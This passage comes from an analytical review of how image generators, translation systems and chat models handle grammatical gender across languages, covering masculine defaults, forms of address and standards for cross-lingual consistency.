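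The prompts also contain gendered words other than the noun. The German template for masculine nouns has *seine Aufgabe* ("his task") where the feminine one has *ihre Aufgabe* ("her task"). French has *concentré* or *concentrée* ("focused"). A model's output could reflect the gender of these words rather than that of the noun. The feminine French prompts also contain masculine phrases such as *un individu* and *un humain*, which might help explain why the feminine effect is so weak. In all five languages, one of the four templates has no such adjective or possessive. Results for that template alone would give a cleaner estimate of the noun's effect, but the main figures combine all four.

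The main figures also leave out pictures that the classifiers labelled "neither". These made up 5.1% of the pictures from the gendered languages (8.9% in Italian), 2.5% from Chinese and 0.4% from English. Omitting this many pictures can't produce a difference of 51 points, and the masculine effect remained when the researchers included them. The omissions could, however, affect a difference of 3 points.

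A more serious possibility is that the models often failed to interpret the nouns and drew a man by default. That would raise the share of men for the masculine nouns, most of which suggest women in English, even if grammar had no effect. It would also explain why the two sets of nouns produced fairly similar shares of men in the original languages, 74% and 62%.

But misunderstanding can't explain why the order of the two sets reversed, since it should bring them closer together. In English translation, the masculine nouns produced 42 points fewer men than the feminine nouns, but in the original languages they produced 12 points more. Gendered words in the prompts are the most obvious cause of the reversal, although the unusual word list makes its exact size hard to trust.

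The researchers tried to rule out differences in meaning by comparing nouns within categories such as occupations. This check is limited for masculine nouns because only 15 of the 89 are occupations, about three per language. Images for French masculine occupational nouns showed an average of 57% men, compared with 27% in English. For all French masculine nouns, the figures were 69% and 18%. The effect was therefore smaller for occupational nouns, such as "doctor", but the comparison includes very few French nouns.

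### Why the two tests seem to disagree

GRAMVIS seems to show a strong effect of grammatical gender, while MAGBIG found no clear link. Much of the conflict comes from the scoring, because GRAMVIS counts how many men appear and MAGBIG measures the distance from an even split. The largest effect in GRAMVIS, a rise from 23% to 74% men, could almost disappear on the MAGBIG scale, where it would be a change from 0.27 to 0.24. This comparison is rough because it uses averages instead of individual prompts.

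The choice of nouns also makes a masculine effect easier to see in GRAMVIS than in MAGBIG. All the masculine nouns in GRAMVIS have a female stereotype, so their English translations produce few images of men, and the share of men can rise a lot. MAGBIG includes plumbers and electricians as well as nurses. If a model already draws 95% of plumbers as men in English, a masculine noun can raise that share by at most 5 percentage points.

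The tests also examine different uses of grammatical gender. A writer who uses *Buchhalter* could have chosen its feminine counterpart, but *der Wildfang*, like French *un individu*, has none. Any effect on nouns like *der Wildfang* would have to come from masculine grammar itself, from the words that agree with the noun, or from a misunderstanding. GRAMVIS therefore can't show how a model reads the generic masculine, even if its figures are right.

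Finally, MAGBIG used MultiFusion, AltDiffusion and three newer multilingual models, while GRAMVIS used commercial systems. When Klassert and colleagues used masculine nouns for occupations, the results ranged from roughly balanced to more than 80% men, depending on the model. A masculine effect could therefore appear in some image generators and be weak or absent in others.

### What else changes with the language

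Even a comparison of German and English that showed the direction of the difference would not isolate the effect of grammar, because the prompt's language can influence the whole picture. *SoS* (Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher, 2026) used prompts in 14 languages to request pictures of people from 171 cultures, such as a Finnish prompt for a photo of a German person. With six of the seven models, prompts in at least two languages produced pictures that looked more like those typical of the prompt's language than like those of the requested culture. Prompts in these languages often produced cultural stereotypes too.

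Klassert and colleagues found that the share of faces classified as white in images from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium rose from 68% for English prompts to 97% for German ones. Whatever caused that change may also lead the model to draw more men in German, for instance if the German captions in its training data accompany different photographs. A difference between languages may therefore not come from grammatical gender. Comparing a masculine noun with another wording in the same language avoids much of this problem. In the experiment by Böckling and colleagues, FLUX.1 drew 83% men in technical jobs when the German prompt used the masculine and 53% when it used the pair of masculine and feminine forms. But the pair mentions women explicitly, so the 30-point difference does not measure the effect of the masculine alone.

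Some systems also change the prompt before generating the image. DALL-E 3 rewrites requests in more detail and translates German ones into English. This could explain why 72% of the people it drew in technical occupations were men, both for prompts using the German masculine and for English prompts. The rewriting may determine how a masculine form is interpreted, for example by turning *Geologen* into "geologists" or perhaps "male and female geologists".

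### Image models in 2026

The German results published in 2026 come from models released in 2023 and 2024. Balestrio tested two newer systems, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5, in January 2026, but only in English. The prompts were "a person", "an individual", "someone" and "a human being", each with the word "photorealistic". Across 3,200 images, Gemini showed women more often and GPT Image showed men more often. The prompts contained no occupation or grammatical gender, so neither can explain the difference.

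Newer models have not necessarily moved closer to an even split between men and women. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compares four generations of Stable Diffusion on 20 occupations, using 8,000 images from English prompts. Even for occupations historically associated with women, 58% of the images showed men. Depending on the model, 82% to 99% of the scientists were men, although women hold 48% of such jobs in the US figures the researchers used. A smaller comparison suggested slightly less bias in OpenAI's GPT-image-1.

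These English defaults limit how much a masculine noun can raise the share of men in generated images. A generator that mostly draws women for "a person" has more room for an increase than one that already draws mostly men. Two systems could therefore respond equally strongly to *einen Arzt* and still show different increases over English. To compare the effect of grammatical gender on the two systems, researchers would have to test both with masculine nouns, paraphrases and inclusive forms in the same language, for the same occupations.

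## When the output language forces a choice of gender

A language model often has to pick a gender when it translates "I am tired" into Italian, because the adjective must be *stanco* or *stanca*. It also has to choose a gender when it addresses a user in Hebrew or reports its own work in Russian.

### Translating out of English

Early tests mostly examined whether translation systems kept a gender stated in the English. *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) introduced WinoMT, a test of 3,888 English sentences such as "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation". "Her" shows that the doctor is a woman, so a Spanish translation needs *la doctora*, but the paper's example of a biased translation has *el doctor*.

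The researchers tested six systems and eight target languages. Google Translate chose the right gender in 64% of the French translations but only 38% of the Russian ones. When the researchers put "pretty" before mentions of women and "handsome" before mentions of men, its accuracy in Spanish rose from 53% to 64%, so the stereotyped adjectives corrected some translations that the pronoun alone did not.

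Those systems are long out of date. WinoMT is also a poor measure of defaults, because all but 240 of its sentences state the person's gender. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026) reports that when the gender cues were removed, Llama 2 and TowerBase (Llama 2 with further multilingual training) used masculine forms about 85% of the time. On the original sentences, Llama 2 chose the correct gender for 81% of the men and 23% of the women. A model that ignored the pronouns and used the masculine 85% of the time would score 85% and 15%, so the pronouns had little influence on Llama 2's choices.

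Rescigno and colleagues applied their ConGA guidelines to less artificial sentences from an English–Italian collection for studying gender in translation. A linguist tagged 909 English words, including many instances of "I" and "you", as referring to people whose gender the sentence left open. Two models then translated the sentences. The table combines these results with the results for WinoMT sentences without gender cues.

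| Sentences | Model | Masculine | Feminine |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoMT without gender cues | Llama 2, TowerBase | about 85% | about 15% |
| WinoMT without gender cues | TowerInstruct | about 75% | about 25% |
| ConGA | TowerInstruct | 215 (86%) | 35 (14%) |
| ConGA | mBART | 221 (88%) | 29 (12%) |

The ConGA counts total 250 per model, far fewer than 909, partly because translators into Italian can often avoid choosing a gender. Italian speakers usually drop the subject pronoun, and adjectives like *sensibili* ("sensitive") have the same form in the masculine and feminine.

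The counts record grammatical forms, and some of the masculine forms are ordinary Italian usage. When one English sentence described people of unknown gender as "completely convinced", both models wrote *convinti*, the masculine plural, as most Italian translators probably would. Rescigno and colleagues count this as masculine because they don't accept the masculine as a neutral default. A masculine singular for an unknown "you" is harder to defend as generic, so separate counts for singular and plural would have made the result easier to interpret.

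Other examples are plainly mistakes. TowerInstruct translated "you're still dry, you're just being nice" with a feminine adjective for "dry" and a masculine one for "nice", although both describe the same person. When the English identified a woman, TowerInstruct used masculine forms for her in 8 cases and mBART in 25. mBART made the opposite error twice, and TowerInstruct never did.

Part of the masculine default may come from how translation systems choose their output. Vanmassenhove (2024) explains in *Gender Bias in Machine Translation and The Era of Large Language Models* that they produce the most probable translation given their training data. In Europarl, a widely used collection of European Parliament proceedings, male speakers outnumber female speakers two to one. Suppose a system learns from such data that "I am happy" becomes the masculine *content* in French two times out of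 three. If it always produces the more likely form, it will write *content* every time and never the feminine *contente*, which made up a third of the examples. Balancing the data would remove the reason to prefer the masculine, but the system would still give only one translation when both are correct.

### A model that often chose the feminine

Models don't always default to the masculine. In *Current state of LLMs for Arabic dialectal machine translation*, Jon, Bondok and Bojar (2026) manually checked four models' translations of 100 English sentences into Egyptian Arabic. Three defaulted to the masculine when the English left gender open. The fourth, an August 2024 version of Cohere's Command R, often chose the feminine.

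The researchers give no counts, so "frequently" could mean a third of the cases or nearly all of them. They suggest that the behaviour reflects an implicit attempt to reduce bias, but they had no access to the training data and didn't test the idea. Poor translation is an unlikely explanation, since Command R's accuracy score (93 out of 100) was close to those of the other three (93 to 96). The evidence is thin, but it shows that Arabic grammar doesn't force models into a masculine default. A feminine default is still wrong for a user who is a man.

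### Offering both versions or asking

A translation system can avoid guessing by offering both versions. Stanovsky and colleagues mention that Google Translate had begun to let users choose between gendered translations in some cases. Offering both works well for a short sentence about one person. A sentence that mentions three people whose gender is open has eight possible versions, and a full list would be tiresome to read. Marking the alternatives on the individual words would be more practical.

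Chatbots can also explain the ambiguity, but their first translation still matters because a user in a hurry may copy only that. *Gender Resolution in Google Translate and ChatGPT* (Oprea, 2025) tested both systems on 175 ambiguous sentences in five target languages. ChatGPT offered alternatives more often than Google Translate did, but its main translations leaned masculine to a similar extent. Asking for alternatives didn't reliably help with older models. When Vanmassenhove asked GPT-3.5 for alternatives in Italian, the model often introduced new biases and translation errors.

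A chatbot can ask the speaker's gender before it translates. For a cover letter or an email, one question is enough because the user knows the answer. A long document would require many questions, and the user may not know the gender of a stranger quoted in a news article. Sometimes a different word avoids the problem. The Italian word *felice* means "happy" for both men and women, so a translator who uses it instead of *contento* (masculine) or *contenta* (feminine) doesn't need to ask or provide two versions.

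### How "you" and "I" carry gender

Hebrew, Arabic and Russian mark the gender of "you" and "I" in different places. In the table, the masculine form comes first.

| English | Hebrew | Arabic | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You wrote" (to one person) | *katavta* / *katavt* | *katabta* / *katabti* | *ty napisal* / *ty napisala* |
| "You want" | *ata rotse* / *at rotsa* | *turīdu* / *turīdīna* | *ty khochesh* for everyone |
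| "I found" | *matsati* for everyone | *wajadtu* for everyone | *ya nashyol* / *ya nashla* |
| "I think" | *ani choshev* / *ani choshevet* | *aẓunnu* for everyone | *ya dumayu* for everyone |
| "I'm ready" | *ani mukhan* / *ani mukhana* | *anā mustaʿidd* / *anā mustaʿidda* | *ya gotov* / *ya gotova* |

A Russian chatbot can avoid most choices about its user's gender by using the formal *vy* for "you". *Vy* takes plural verbs, so "you wrote" is *vy napisali* for everyone. In Polish, formal address requires choosing a gender, because the formal words for "you" are *pan* for a man and *pani* for a woman.

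Writing hides some of the differences. Hebrew and Arabic texts usually omit short vowels, so *katavta* and *katavt* look the same, but a voice assistant has to pick one when it reads the word aloud.

Stereotypes can influence these choices even when the person is just "you" or "I". In Vanmassenhove's examples of translation from English to French, "you are beautiful" became *tu es belle* (feminine), while "you are smart" became *tu es intelligent* (masculine). *Women Are Beautiful, Men Are Leaders* (2023) tests for this systematically with sentences like "I am emotional", which a Slovak translator must render as *som emotívny* (masculine) or *som emotívna* (feminine). Since nothing else in the sentence indicates gender, the ending shows which gender the system associates with being emotional.

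There seems to be no published count of how often chatbots use masculine forms to address a user of unknown gender in Hebrew, Arabic or Russian. The closest measurements are of texts that models write on a user's behalf.

### Cover letters in the user's name

Ducel, Névéol and Fort (2024), in *Évaluation automatique des biais de genre dans des modèles de langue auto-régressifs*, had models complete job application letters in French and Italian. The main French prompts contained no gendered words about the applicant. One began *Je possède un diplôme de* ("I have a degree in"), continued with one of 203 occupational fields, and ended just before the applicant's reasons for applying. Software then found the gendered nouns, adjectives and participles that referred to "I" and labelled each letter with the gender most of them had. Its label was right for about 93% of 600 French letters that one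 of the researchers had also labelled by hand.

In a second experiment, the prompt began "I am a graduate in", with the French word for "graduate" in one of four forms.

| Wording of the French prompt | Masculine letters | Feminine letters | No gender | Equally mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without gendered words | 42% | 20% | 35% | 3% |
| *diplômé* (masculine) | 60% | 8% | 30% | 2% |
| *diplômée* (feminine) | 14% | 51% | 31% | 5% |
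| *diplômé(e)* | 33% | 11% | 51% | 5% |
| *diplômé·e* | 37% | 15% | 46% | 3% |

About a third of the letters from the first prompts never revealed the applicant's gender, so French grammar did not force the models to choose one. When they did choose, they used the masculine twice as often as the feminine. Letters for hairdressing and childcare leaned feminine, while those for masonry and electrical work leaned masculine.

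Writing *diplômée* in a request shows that the applicant is a woman, but 18% of the letters written in response were mostly masculine or equally mixed. With *diplômé*, 10% were mostly feminine or equally mixed. For operating construction machinery, the models overrode the feminine in 52% of letters. This is more serious than a wrong guess, because an applicant who overlooks it sends an employer a letter with grammatical mistakes about her own gender.

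Both inclusive forms made neutral letters more common, but masculine letters still outnumbered feminine ones by more than two to one. Image generators, by contrast, had often drawn women when given inclusive forms. The effect evidently depends on the model and the task, so a user can't count on an inclusive form to balance the result.

In Italian, 50% of the letters were masculine and only 6% feminine. *You'll be a nurse, my son!* (Ducel, Névéol and Fort, 2024) reports the same ratio of about eight to one for a larger set of more than 4,100 Italian letters. The paper's gender gap, which is the share of masculine letters minus the share of feminine ones, averaged 44 points in Italian and 22 in French, but much of that difference comes from the choice of models. Cerbero in Italian and Vigogne in French, both fine-tuned to follow instructions, had similar gaps of 71 and 69 points, but Cerbero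 was one of only two models in the Italian average, while Vigogne was one of six in the French. Averaging only Vigogne and XGLM, the one model tested in both languages, gives a French gap of 35 points.

XGLM's results are better evidence of a difference between the languages, since its gap was 1 point in French and 14 points in Italian, but the occupational fields also differed.

### Chat models and the masculine

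Most of the models in the first cover-letter experiment were trained only to continue text, not to act as assistants. *Introducing MascuLead* (Ducel, André and colleagues, 2025) therefore repeated the French test with four newer models, each in a basic version and a version tuned to follow instructions or chat.

| Model | Gender gap, basic version | Gender gap, tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 1 | 48 |
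| CroissantLLM | −8 | 24 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 24 | 57 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33 | 66 |

The gap between the shares of masculine and feminine letters grew in all four models. This could be because a tuned model favours the masculine more strongly, or because it writes fewer letters without gendered words. For example, if masculine letters rise from 20% to 60% and feminine ones from 10% to 30%, the gap triples while the ratio stays at two to one. The published leaderboard doesn't separate these two causes. But the tuned Llama's gap of 66 points is possible only if masculine letters outnumber feminine ones by nearly five to one, so it had a strong masculine default whatever its basic version did.

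Some of the basic models also wrote poor letters. About 40% of Mistral's were in English. If the software counted these as neutral, leaving them out would raise Mistral's gap only from 0.7 to about 1.2 points, so the English letters can't explain the jump to 48. Gibberish may explain more of it.

In translation, the difference was in the other direction, with the instruction-tuned TowerInstruct using the feminine more often than TowerBase. Instruction tuning evidently doesn't always shift a model's default gender the same way. All of these models are also small and date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are a weak guide to the assistants people use in late 2026.

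### When the user's grammar reveals gender

Users often reveal their gender without meaning to. A Russian woman who types *ya napisala pis'mo* ("I wrote a letter") identifies herself as a woman by using the feminine verb form. The first person singular is unusually clear evidence because it is rarely used generically. A Russian woman may use a masculine noun for a mixed group, but she would not normally write *ya napisal* about herself.

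Models do use such cues, but they sometimes infer too much from them. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) quotes Gemini 2.5's reasoning about a French speaker who had said *nous sommes heureux* ("we are happy") and *nous constatons tous* ("we all note"). The model treated the masculine plurals as a very strong indicator that the speaker was a man, but a French woman speaking for a mixed group would ordinarily use the same generic masculine forms.

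With spoken input, the voice is another cue. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) finds that speech translation models rely heavily on the word "I" when choosing the speaker's gender. In one model, "I" was the most influential word in 36% to 46% of the cases where hiding parts of the input changed the gender, depending on the target language. The models seem to use the word to access the sound of the voice. This mattered more for feminine translations, while masculine ones depended more on the model's existing bias. A woman's voice may therefore have to outweigh a masculine default to change the translation.

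Knowing the user's gender lets a model use the right grammatical forms, but it could also change the substance of an answer. The evidence for this second effect is indirect. In *Implicit bias in LLMs*, Etgar, Oestreicher-Singer and Yahav asked GPT-4 in English where a 30-year-old with $150,000 should invest. They wrote six prompts that varied the user's income and profession, and sent each one 400 times. At the lowest income, for example, the user was either a pre-school teacher or a construction worker.

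Users in professions that GPT-4 associated with women received less risky advice, in a simpler and more patronising tone. Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper, reported that 20% of them were offered alternative investments, compared with 44% of users in professions associated with men.

Gender may not explain all of these differences. A nurse and a web developer on the same salary could have different pensions, job security and chances of starting a business, and an adviser might reasonably take these into account. Grammar would allow a cleaner experiment. In Russian, "I have saved $150,000" begins *ya nakopil* if the user is a man and *ya nakopila* if the user is a woman. A researcher could change only the verb ending, keeping the profession and everything else the same, and see whether the advice changes.

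### Test questions that address women in the masculine

A wrong form of address may also affect the user. In *The effect of language on performance*, Tamar Kricheli-Katz and Tali Regev gave a maths test to a large representative sample of Hebrew-speaking adults in Israel. Women did worse when the questions addressed them in the masculine than in the feminine. Addressing women in the feminine and men in the masculine reduced the gender gap in scores by a third, compared with using the masculine for everyone.

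Kricheli-Katz and Regev suggest that the masculine makes women feel the test is not meant for them, so they expect less of themselves and try less hard. It may also remind them of the stereotype that women are bad at maths. Men also did worse when the questions addressed them in the wrong gender, according to the summary of the results in *Are Second Person Masculine Generics Easier to Process for Men*. This finding fits the first explanation.

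Results from a real exam fit the second explanation better. In *Gender-Neutral Language and Gender Disparities*, Cohen, Karelitz and colleagues (2023) studied scores after the institute that runs Israel's college admission tests made the tests' language more gender-neutral. Women did better on the quantitative questions, which narrowed the gap with men. Their verbal scores didn't change, and neither did men's scores on either kind of question. If masculine address simply put women off, one would expect their verbal scores to improve too. Both explanations may be partly right.

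*האם השפה העברית מכשילה נשים?* ("Does the Hebrew language fail women?"), which covers five experiments, reports that women did best when the test addressed them in the masculine plural, and men did no worse. The researchers also tried slash forms that show both endings. The plural finding may be the most useful for a chatbot. When tutoring in Hebrew, it could write *kitvu* ("write", to several people) instead of the singular *ktov* (masculine) or *kitvi* (feminine).

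The results are less certain to carry over to chatbots, since none of these experiments used one. An exam is stressful and its wording is fixed, whereas a student can tell a chatbot to use the feminine. But a chatbot tutor that writes the masculine *ktov* to everyone is using the form that women did worse with, and some students may not think to ask for the feminine.

### The assistant's own gender

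An assistant that says "I found" in Russian has to choose between the masculine *nashyol* and the feminine *nashla*, and Polish past-tense verbs also mark gender. *The Limits of BPE Tokenization in Polish* (2026) describes three things a model might do: adopt the user's gender, mirror the user's forms or switch between genders during the conversation. It doesn't measure how often each happens and calls for a separate study of longer conversations.

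For Russian and Hebrew too, the evidence on assistants' own gender appears to consist only of user reports. In *Complaint Regarding Role Logic Violation in ChatGPT (Plus Subscription)*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a Russian blogger describes asking ChatGPT to play a female character. When reporting a search result, it used the masculine *nashyol* ("found"). It then apologised repeatedly for writing the feminine *nashla*, which would have been correct but which, according to the blogger, it had never used. The blogger, who has dyslexia, worries about missing such errors in scripts for publication.

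One complaint can't show how common the problem is. It is also about ChatGPT failing to keep to a gender the user had chosen, so it doesn't show which gender ChatGPT uses by default.

There is better evidence about how people perceive an assistant. In the experiments in *ChatGPT Is More Likely to Be Perceived as Male Than Female* (2023), participants perceived ChatGPT as male by default, whether or not they had seen what it could do. The perception could reverse when the researchers highlighted abilities that people associate with women, such as emotional support. If Russian speakers share the male default, some may find a masculine *nashyol* unremarkable, so a lack of complaints would not mean that the form is neutral.

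The words an assistant uses can also change the gender people attribute to it. Japanese has several words for "I", some of which suggest a man or a woman. *Silver-Tongued and Sundry* (2024) reports that changing the pronoun ChatGPT used for itself changed the gender participants attributed to it. *Watashi* written in its Chinese character came across as somewhat feminine, although the researchers had expected it to be hard to assign a gender. They suggest that it may sound too polite, and that Japanese speakers associate this kind of modesty with women.

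Russian and Hebrew assistants can often avoid the choice. A Russian assistant can report search results with *Vot chto nashlos'* ("here is what turned up"), and a Hebrew assistant can replace "I think" with *nir'e li* ("it seems to me"). Both phrases are ordinary, and neither gives the assistant a gender. But a user who has asked for a female character would still expect the feminine *nashla* ("found"), and an assistant that never used the past tense about itself would soon sound odd.

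## What consistent behaviour across languages could mean

An assistant that reports a search result with *ya nashyol* in Russian and "I found" in English uses a masculine form only in Russian. It would be odd to call this inconsistent, since the English verb has no masculine form. But something should presumably stay the same when a user switches languages. It could be the kind of wording, how often the model assumes each gender, or the principle it uses to choose its words.

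### Three standards for the doctor story

A same-wording standard would require the model to use the same kind of form in every language. Since Finnish has no masculine, that form would have to leave gender open. A Finnish story already does this with *lääkäri* and *hän*, and an English one can use "the doctor" and "they". A German story would need a gender star in every noun and article that refers to the doctor, or a word like *Person*, throughout. Readers might still react differently across languages. In the experiments on human readers, French full pairs removed the lean towards men, while the German gender star produced a slight lean towards women.

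Under a same-readings standard, a model is consistent if the gender mix of its characters is similar in every language, whatever grammatical forms it uses. If 50 of 100 English stories have a female doctor, roughly 50 of 100 German, French and Finnish stories should too. In German, the model would write *die Ärztin* in half of its stories and *der Arzt* in the rest, and both are ordinary German. The standard's weakness is that a model with 95 male doctors per 100 stories in every language would also meet it.

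Under a same-principle standard, the model follows one rule in every language and lets each language's conventions determine the words. The rule might be to write as a careful native writer would, without assuming that a masculine noun means the character is a man. This standard allows for differences between languages, but it is also the easiest to abuse. If a developer shortens the rule to "write ordinary German", a model could make every German doctor a man and the developer could defend that as convention. The rule therefore needs a result that someone can check, most obviously the number of characters of each gender.

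### A German user who writes "Arzt"

The three standards conflict when a user types *Schreib eine Kurzgeschichte über einen Arzt* and expects ordinary German in reply. A story full of *Ärzt\*in* meets the same-wording standard but departs from the style the user chose. A story about *eine Ärztin* is ordinary German and brings the German readings closer to the English ones, but it is wrong if the user meant a man. A story about a man avoids that risk, but if every German user gets one while English users get a mix of men and women, the readings differ between the languages.

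Some difference may be correct. Suppose a share *m* of the people who write *einen Arzt* mean a man, and the rest leave the gender open. Let *q* be the share of men that the model should produce when gender is open. The share of male doctors that would suit everyone is then

*m* + (1 − *m*) × *q*

If *m* is 30% and *q* is one half, the result is 65%. A model that makes 65% of doctors male in German and 50% in English might therefore be giving users of both languages what they asked for. There seems to be no published estimate of *m* for chatbot requests. It probably varies by noun, as generic use did in the German press texts.

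But hitting 65% overall isn't enough, because the model can't identify which users mean a man. The table shows what would happen if the model chose at random for 100 such users, 30 of whom want a man.

| Share of male doctors | Users who wanted a man and got a woman | Share of men seen by the other 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 65% | 10 or 11 | 65% |
| 50% | 15 | 50% |

Asking the user would solve this, but the interruption seems excessive for a short story. If the model doesn't ask, the developer has to weigh two kinds of error. A user who wanted a man will notice a woman at once and can correct the model in one message. A user with no preference is unlikely to complain about getting a man, and can't see that everyone else got one too. A developer who relied on complaints would therefore favour the masculine even if most users had no preference.

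The conflict is much smaller when the answer refers to no particular doctor. A German answer about when to seek medical help can use the usual idiom, *zum Arzt gehen* ("go to the doctor"). A developer could accept the masculine there and still want half of the doctors in stories to be women.

### When only the language changes

Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2026), in *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation*, define inconsistency more exactly. Their example is a British user who asks a question about literature and gets Shakespeare in English but Cervantes in Spanish. They write *M*(*u*, *x*, *l*) for the answer of a model *M* to a user with identity *u*, who asks a question with content *x* in language *l*. The model is inconsistent if, for some pair of languages,

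*M*(*u*, *x*, *l*₁) ≠ *M*(*u*, *x*, *l*₂)

The inequality refers only to a difference in meaning, so the definition doesn't support the same-wording standard.

Specifying the user's identity matters because the language of a request is otherwise a clue to it. Someone who asks in Spanish for a famous writer, without revealing anything else, may well prefer Cervantes. But once the model has been told that the user is British, Resck and colleagues regard switching to Cervantes in Spanish as a failure to follow instructions.

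They also separate consistency from accuracy and from respect for the user's stated identity. A model that gets 60% of the questions right in each of two languages is still inconsistent if it fails on different questions, while one that gives the same wrong answer in both is consistent. A model is also consistent if it gives a Mexican user the typical US answer in every language, or if it has been told that its user is a woman and addresses her in the masculine in Hebrew, Russian and French.

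Resck and colleagues tested three models on 391 multiple-choice items about everyday life in eight languages. They measured agreement across languages with a version of Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and about 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The scores were 0.31 for Qwen2.5-3B, 0.41 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.58 for Gemma-2-27B. These prompts didn't specify a nationality, so some of the disagreement may have been reasonable adaptation to the language. When the prompt did specify one, the average scores rose only to 0.32, 0.42 and 0.62. But that prompt began "You are a person from Mexico", which gives the nationality to the model instead of the user, so it is a weak test of what happens when users state their own.

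The definition needs a change before it fits the doctor story, because it assumes one answer per question. Suppose a model writes about a female doctor half of the time in both English and Finnish. If one picks a story at random from each language, the two doctors will differ in gender half of the time, although the language has made no difference. A model that always writes about a man would never disagree with itself. For stories, one should compare the shares:

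*P*(woman | *u*, *x*, *l*₁) = *P*(woman | *u*, *x*, *l*₂)

Kappa would not distinguish the two models either. The balanced model would score about 0 because its stories agree only by chance, and the other model would score 0 because Resck and colleagues assign that value when every answer is the same.

The definition also requires the content *x* to be the same in both languages. The English and Finnish doctor requests meet this condition. The German one meets it only if the user means *einen Arzt* generically, so whether a difference in the model's behaviour between German and English is an inconsistency can depend on what the user meant.

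### Medical answers

Medicine is a useful comparison because an answer there could do harm either by changing with the language or by staying the same. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero et al., 2026) reviews research on both sides. Most multilingual tests translate the questions from one language, keep the original answers and count any deviation as an error. Other researchers object that correct advice can depend on where the patient lives. For example, to decide who needs treatment for osteoporosis, US guidelines combine bone density with a risk calculator of about ten variables, while guidelines in German-speaking countries use a tool that includes bone density, gender, age and about fifty other variables.

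Bui and colleagues asked 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the US to choose between the two positions. Only 19% of the anthropologists thought the answer should be the same in every language, compared with 54% of the medical professionals and 61% of the researchers in language technology. Among the medical professionals, 65% in Germany, 53% in Spain and 43% in the US favoured the same answer. The German medical group was the only one of the six medical and technical groups that differed reliably from an even split, though some groups were small (one had 21 people).

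The question itself may have caused some of the disagreement. The option favouring adaptation tied the answer to the culture of the language used. A Spanish speaker who lives in Berlin needs Germany's screening rules explained in Spanish, and a respondent thinking of such a patient would have had trouble choosing. Bui and colleagues warn that language is a poor guide to culture, since a question in Spanish could come from Madrid, rural Oaxaca or Buenos Aires.

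They also distinguish the content of an answer from the way the model communicates it, although the survey didn't ask about these separately. The distinction fits the doctor story well, since the doctor's gender is part of the content, while the choice among *Arzt*, *Ärztin* and *Ärzt\*in* is at least partly a matter of communication. A developer could keep the content the same across languages and let the communication vary. The two can't be fully separated, because choosing *Ärztin* in German also makes the doctor a woman.

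Bui and colleagues found no study that tested whether giving the same answer in every language serves users better than adapting it to each one. They also could not replace the survey by asking models to answer as professionals. Models playing medical professionals chose the same answer for every language 84% of the time, far more often than real medical professionals did.

### What developers say they intend

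OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. It announced the current version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which argues that models must understand people's intentions and not just interpret their specific instructions. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) mentions a new subsection on using conversations, memories and other context to work out what people want. OpenAI also added a default of following relevant social norms. Cornelißen's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that OpenAI dropped most of its detailed style rules and that style should now depend more on users' preferences.

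Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that when a request is ambiguous, the model should cover the possible meanings in its answer if it can and ask for clarification as needed. It should use what it knows about the user without overgeneralising from it or overriding the details of the request. OpenAI also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants".

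On these principles, the German user should get ordinary German. The warning against overgeneralising suggests that someone who once wrote *Arzt* hasn't asked for male characters from then on. Covering both meanings makes sense when translating a sentence, where the model can give both *stanco* and *stanca*, but few people want two versions of the same story.

The Spec also ranks instructions. In an earlier version, from October (OpenAI, 2025), the instructions of an application's developer outranked those of its users. Guidelines ranked lowest, and context could override them without an explicit request. If a user asked the model to talk like a pirate, for instance, the guideline against swearing no longer applied. By the same logic, a user who writes with gender stars could get them in the reply without asking, unless the developer had forbidden them. In OpenAI's own consumer products,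 adaptation to local custom could override only these guidelines, except where the law required more. Mowshowitz finds the ranking essentially unchanged in 2026. This ranking comes closest to a same-principle standard, with firm rules that hold everywhere and weaker defaults that vary.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on character and judgment than on rules. It asks Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, to respect users' unstated standards, and to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. It also warns against unfounded assumptions about a user's age. In one of its examples, a company has told Claude to answer only in formal English, and a user writes in French. Claude should consider whether the company cared about the formality or the English, and if it can't tell, it might answer formally in both languages.

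None of these principles settles whether *einen Arzt* means a man, or how many doctors in stories should be women. A developer could follow them all and still release a model whose fictional doctors are women half of the time in English and a fifth of the time in German. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's Spec have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The German doctor would make a better example. These documents also only describe what developers intend, and Cornelißen quotes OpenAI's admission that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec.

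### Spelling rules and claims about readers

If a model should follow each language's conventions, it matters who sets them, and the authorities disagree about more than spelling.

The Council for German Orthography sets the official spelling for schools and public authorities. In 2021 it declined to add the gender star to its rules, and in 2023 it described such signs inside words as outside the core of German spelling. It said that writers should use gender-sensitive language for everyone, but that spelling rules alone can't bring this about. It did not argue that masculine forms are sufficient.

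The Real Academia Española makes the broader claim that the masculine is the unmarked gender in Spanish, which speakers use when sex is irrelevant. In a 2020 report on inclusive language, the academy defended masculine plurals such as *los ciudadanos* ("citizens") in Spain's constitution, arguing that they include women. It considers the routine use of pairs like *ciudadanos y ciudadanas* unnecessary and rejects new endings such as the *-e* in *todes* ("everyone").

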